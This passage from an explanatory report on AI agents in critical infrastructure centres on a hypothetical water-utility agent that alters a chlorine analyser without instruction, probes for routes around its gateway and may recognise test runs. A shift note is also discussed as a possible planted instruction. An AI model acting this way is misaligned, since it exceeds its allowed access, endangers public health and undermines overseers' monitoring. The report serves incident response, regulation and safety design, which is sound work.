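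**Finding the cause.** The next day, the engineer finds a shift note from 21:40: "Analyser 1 reads low, correct by 0.15." If an intruder wrote it, the agent's first change counts as instructed. If the technician wrote it for colleagues, it is unclear whether that change was instructed, because the technician works for the operator but was not addressing the agent. Nobody asked for the second change in either case, so it looks uninstructed. The night may therefore include both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, and the utility should report it as both until it knows more.

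**Telling others.** The utility needs to tell the health authority and the supplier that night. The supplier can then check whether the agent has done the same elsewhere and warn other utilities. The utility should report any suspected attack to CISA. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of control incidents to NIST and NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did and why. The next section covers the reports that the law requires.

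Closing the connection and correcting the analyser repairs the immediate fault. The Key Practices add that, before restart, operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. In a replay, the 0.2 mg/L alarm would again miss the agent's first change. The utility could add an alarm for any difference above 0.1 mg/L that lasts 30 minutes. In the replay, the new alarm would sound at 22:30, and the plant would send out weak water for half an hour instead of four hours.

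The utility could also rerun the same night with the agent 60 times in a simulator, leaving the connection open. Even if the agent never touched the analyser, the chance of it doing so on another such night could still be as high as 5% under the 3/*n* rule, and the agent might have recognised the test. The decision to restart should therefore rest mainly on safeguards that work even if the agent tries again.

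Under the Key Practices, senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before an agent resumes, and the organisation documents the risk it has accepted. At the utility, the agent should return to work in stages, as a new version would.

### Learning from near misses

If a firewall had blocked the agent's attempt to reach the analyser, nobody would have received weak water. The utility would still have learned that its agent looks for ways around the gateway, and every other utility with the same agent could have learned this too if someone had told them.

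The aviation industry learned the value of such warnings from a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others, with funding from the FAA. People can be candid because NASA does not regulate them, and it removes names before it shares lessons from the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid an FAA penalty, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

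The agencies' request for voluntary near-miss reports resembles this system in one respect, since NIST is not a regulator either. But voluntary guidance cannot protect a utility from a penalty or a lawsuit. The National Law Review notes that the Key Practices do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. That is sensible for each company, but it may prevent useful warnings from reaching other plants.

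NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formally notifying an authority. Near misses fit better under ongoing sharing, provided that plant owners take part as well as developers. As TechRadar notes, a developer can see what its agent attempted, but only the organisation where the agent works can see the effects.

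A pilot usually knows when a near miss has occurred, but an agent's near miss may appear only as a line in a log. The gateway normally refuses two proposals a day, or 730 a year, and reporting them all would make the important ones hard to find. The utility could report only attempts to reach something other than the set-point and events in which a single remaining safeguard prevented harm. The number of reports would not measure how often agents go wrong, because it also depends on how carefully people look for such events and how willing they are to report them.

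## Which requirements are law, and who checks them?

Most of the documents discussed so far are voluntary, including NIST's frameworks and the nine agencies' advice on AI in OT. In the European Union, an agent that doses drinking water may have to meet legal requirements from 2 December 2027, but its maker would check compliance itself. In the United States, the law sets limits for the water but few requirements for the software that chooses the dose.

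### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can make a standard compulsory. Reliability standards for US power companies were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

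The EU more often uses harmonised standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it asks a European standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard counts as meeting the AI Act requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they must show that it is good enough.

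A buyer can also write a standard into a tender or contract. If the water utility's contract requires equipment certified to IEC 62443, a supplier who delivers anything else is in breach. The clause has to be specific, because a court has no pass mark for judging whether a supplier kept a promise to "follow the AI Risk Management Framework".

Insurers have a similar influence through the questions they ask before offering cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, saying the customer had overstated its use of a second authentication step at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

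Courts may use a standard as evidence of reasonable care even if nobody was obliged to follow it, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In a US case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm in 1928 because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeal court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers of AI-controlled machines in the EU to limit their liability by assessing risks against current technical standards and the state of science and technology until harmonised standards exist.

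### Is the water agent a safety component?

The AI Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself one of those products, provided the product requires an outside assessment. A separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's *Recital 55* says the failure of these components could endanger life and health on a large scale, and gives a system that monitors water pressure as one example.

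Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover the water agent therefore depends on what "safety component" means. The EU changed the definition in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

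A supplier might try to avoid the rules by describing the agent as a tool for saving chemicals. That would be hard to defend if the agent's goal also includes keeping the water properly disinfected, because disinfection exists to protect health. The design also matters, as it did for the usage levels in TR 5469. If the gateway enforces a minimum dose, the supplier can argue that a failure of the agent would do little harm.

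So the design that protects the town may also take the agent out of the high-risk class. That is reasonable for the agent, but the AI Act would then not require anyone to check whether the gateway's minimum is right, because the gateway only applies rules that people wrote and the Act does not treat such programs as AI.

A lawyer could also argue that nothing failed or malfunctioned on the night of the storm, because the agent's software was working and 0.6 mg/L was within the permitted range.

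The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as making infrastructure AI high-risk only if it meets several conditions together. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that human involvement does not take a system out of the class. The utility therefore could not avoid the rules just by having its operator approve every change. The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

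### The new dates and the exemption

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, including water supply, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the supplier first sells the water agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. But the supplier updates the agent every four weeks, and someone has to decide whether each update is significant. Switching to a new model would probably count as a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake would not. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to release early and to describe later changes as small.

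Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These systems may include the water agent if a town council runs the utility.

### Machinery and cybersecurity law

Suppose the utility also buys a robot that moves drums of chlorine and uses a learned vision system to stop when someone comes near. The robot will be covered by the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

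The regulation has special rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess these functions before sale. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These rules clearly cover a system that keeps learning after installation, but it is less clear whether they cover a model that its maker trains once and then freezes.

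Before the Omnibus, the robot's maker would have faced high-risk requirements under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Now the Machinery Regulation is the main law for the robot, and the Commission must add requirements to it that reflect those in the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP describes the change as a reorganisation of duties, and its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months before the added requirements apply, the maker may have to follow the rules on self-evolving behaviour without them. Harmonised machinery standards for AI do not exist yet, so the Omnibus lets makers rely on those written for the AI Act.

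The chlorine agent probably falls outside machinery law, which mainly protects people near a machine. It could fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, their products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, have secure default settings, and receive security updates, normally for at least five years.

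Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant parts of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. It must still meet separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, which are more relevant to a failure such as a badly chosen dose.

### How far the standards have got

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that published it, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it is not specific to any sector. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The supplier can use the standard to show that it has a procedure for testing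 the agent, but not that the agent doses correctly in a storm.

The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is more relevant to that question. It was still a draft open for comment when CEN-CENELEC's members received it in May 2026.

The standards bodies have tried to work faster. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they may skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the preceding consultation goes well, and address comments from the consultation in the next version. A supplier may therefore have to work with a first edition that has known faults.

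### What binds US operators

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to owners and operators of the high-voltage power system. They cover access to control systems, software changes, suppliers and incident response. NERC and its regional bodies audit compliance, and a fine can exceed a million dollars per violation per day.

An agent that scheduled a power station's output would need controlled access under these standards, and staff would have to authorise software changes on the systems covered. But if the model ran on the supplier's servers, the supplier could change it while the station's records of installed software stayed the same. The CIP standards also contain no test of whether a schedule was sensible. Other NERC standards partly compensate by setting measurable performance requirements, such as how closely operators must match generation to demand.

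Water utilities have fewer cybersecurity duties. Under a 2018 law, those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to automated systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. They do not have to submit the assessment. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after states and water associations sued.

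Drinking-water law does regulate the resulting chlorine level. A utility that treats river water must not let the chlorine level in water entering its pipes stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours, and the annual average must not exceed 4.0 mg/L. States can set stricter limits, like the invented one of 0.5 mg/L. Meeting a legal limit is weak evidence of good judgement. Under the federal minimum alone, the agent's 0.6 mg/L on the night of the storm would have been lawful when the water left the plant, even though only about 0.2 mg/L remained at the edge of town.

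### Vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rule on how fully driverless vehicle systems behave, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles.

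A manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and its test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these measures and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The January draft required performance at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An assessor still has to judge what such a driver would have done.

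The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including EU countries and Japan, approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. The agreement requires at least six months' notice for a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before about the end of 2026.

The United States belongs to a different agreement, which has its own version of the rules. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this version takes effect in a country only through that country's own rule-making. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require recalls. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

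### Reports the law requires

The deadlines and the events that trigger them differ widely. In the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that supplies a system under its own name.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Does it apply if security held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (for water supply, from December 2027) | The provider of a high-risk system | Events such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
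| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's maker | A vulnerability under attack, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | No |
| NERC CIP | The power company | A reportable cyber incident | One hour after staff classify it | No |
| US vehicle crash order | The car's maker or operator | Crashes above a set severity | Five days for the most serious | Yes |
| US drinking-water rules | The utility | An emergency, such as an interruption of key treatment | 24 hours, to the public | Yes |

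When the water agent altered the chlorine analyser, under-chlorinated water flowed for four hours, but nobody was known to have fallen ill. The agent's supplier would probably not have had to report this under the AI Act. None of these laws requires a supplier to report that its agent tried to reach the analyser and failed, so reporting such attempts is still voluntary.

### Who does the checking?

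Under EU law, the provider of an AI system for the water supply assesses the system itself. Outside organisations called notified bodies carry out some assessments, but among the listed uses, they currently assess only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.

| Checker | Example | What it can do | Weakness with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | AI in the EU's water supply, and US cars | Run many tests and see all its own records | Wants to sell, and may know little about another company's model |
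| An accredited third party | Learned safety functions in EU machinery | Compare the design and tests with a standard before sale | Its certificate may be out of date after the next update |
| A regulator | NERC's auditors, NHTSA and state water agencies | Demand records, and order changes or impose fines | Often arrives after the harm |
| An insurer | Cyber and liability policies | Charge more, set conditions or refuse cover | Relies on the customer's answers and has few past losses to learn from |

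A competent third party could assess the gateway thoroughly, because it has only a few rules and the assessor can test each one. The assessor could also test the agent in simulated storms without access to the model's internals. But without the developer's help, the assessor would know as little as the utility does about the model's training data and upcoming updates, so any certificate should lapse when the model changes.

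The Omnibus lists codes that outside bodies use to specify which kinds of AI they want approval to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". It defines the scope of a body's approval but does not provide a method for testing an agent.

Supervision is also split between regulators. National authorities supervise AI in critical infrastructure, even if one company developed both the model and the agent, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. If a national authority traced the low dose on the night of the storm to a flaw in the model, it could act on the agent but would need the Commission to deal with the model.

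An insurer has money at stake and does not need to prove a breach of the law before it acts. It could, for example, make cover conditional on a storm minimum in the gateway. But it could also exclude losses caused by AI, which would protect the insurer without making the town any safer.

### Dividing duties in the supply chain

Suppose one company develops the model, an integrator builds it into a water agent, and the utility operates the agent. If the agent is high-risk, the AI Act divides the work as follows:

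- **The model developer** gives the integrator documentation about what the model can do and where its limits lie.
- **The integrator** is the provider and has most of the duties, including risk management, testing, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. It must also design the agent so that people can oversee it.
- **The utility** follows the instructions, assigns competent staff to oversee the agent, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells the integrator about serious incidents.

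The integrator is therefore responsible for a model it may be unable to inspect. To reduce this problem, the Act requires the integrator and the developer to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. Since the Omnibus, a company that breaches this duty can be fined. A small integrator may still have little bargaining power with a large developer.

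The utility could also become the provider without intending to. If it connected a general-purpose agent to the chlorine set-point, it would change the agent's purpose and might make the agent high-risk. The original supplier would then have to share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of sale could leave the utility with all the provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them, so the utility should read the terms before connecting the agent.

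A separate EU law on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone made ill by a defective agent could claim against the integrator, and also against the developer if the model was a defective component. In the United States, how liability is divided between them depends mainly on state law and on the contract, in which suppliers often cap what they will pay.

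### The water agent on two routes

The integrator plans to start selling the agent in the EU in March 2028. It first concludes that the agent is a safety component, because the agent's goal includes disinfection. The integrator sets up its quality system under EN 18286, obtains the model's documentation, tests how the agent handles storms and writes up the results. It then signs a declaration that the agent complies, adds the CE mark and registers the agent with the national authorities. The utility trains its operators and switches the agent on.

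Nobody outside the two companies has had to examine the agent by this point. A national authority may ask for the file later, but will probably start with systems that have already caused trouble. If the utility wants an independent opinion before the agent doses any water, it has to require one in the contract.

**In the United States**, the same agent doesn't need federal approval as an AI system. States commonly review major changes to water treatment but may differ on whether new software counts as one, so the utility should ask the state's drinking-water agency whether it needs a permit. The utility includes the agent in its next risk assessment and certifies to the EPA that the assessment is complete. After that, the state receives the utility's chlorine readings, which show the agent's results but not how it chose the doses.

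The contract has to cover most of the remaining requirements, such as notice of model changes and access to the supplier's records. The utility's insurer may add conditions.

If residents fell ill and sued, their lawyers would probably use the voluntary documents as evidence of what a careful utility does. They could start with the nine agencies' warning against using language models for safety decisions. The utility would need its hazard analysis, test results and the gateway's records to explain why it had let a language model choose the dose.
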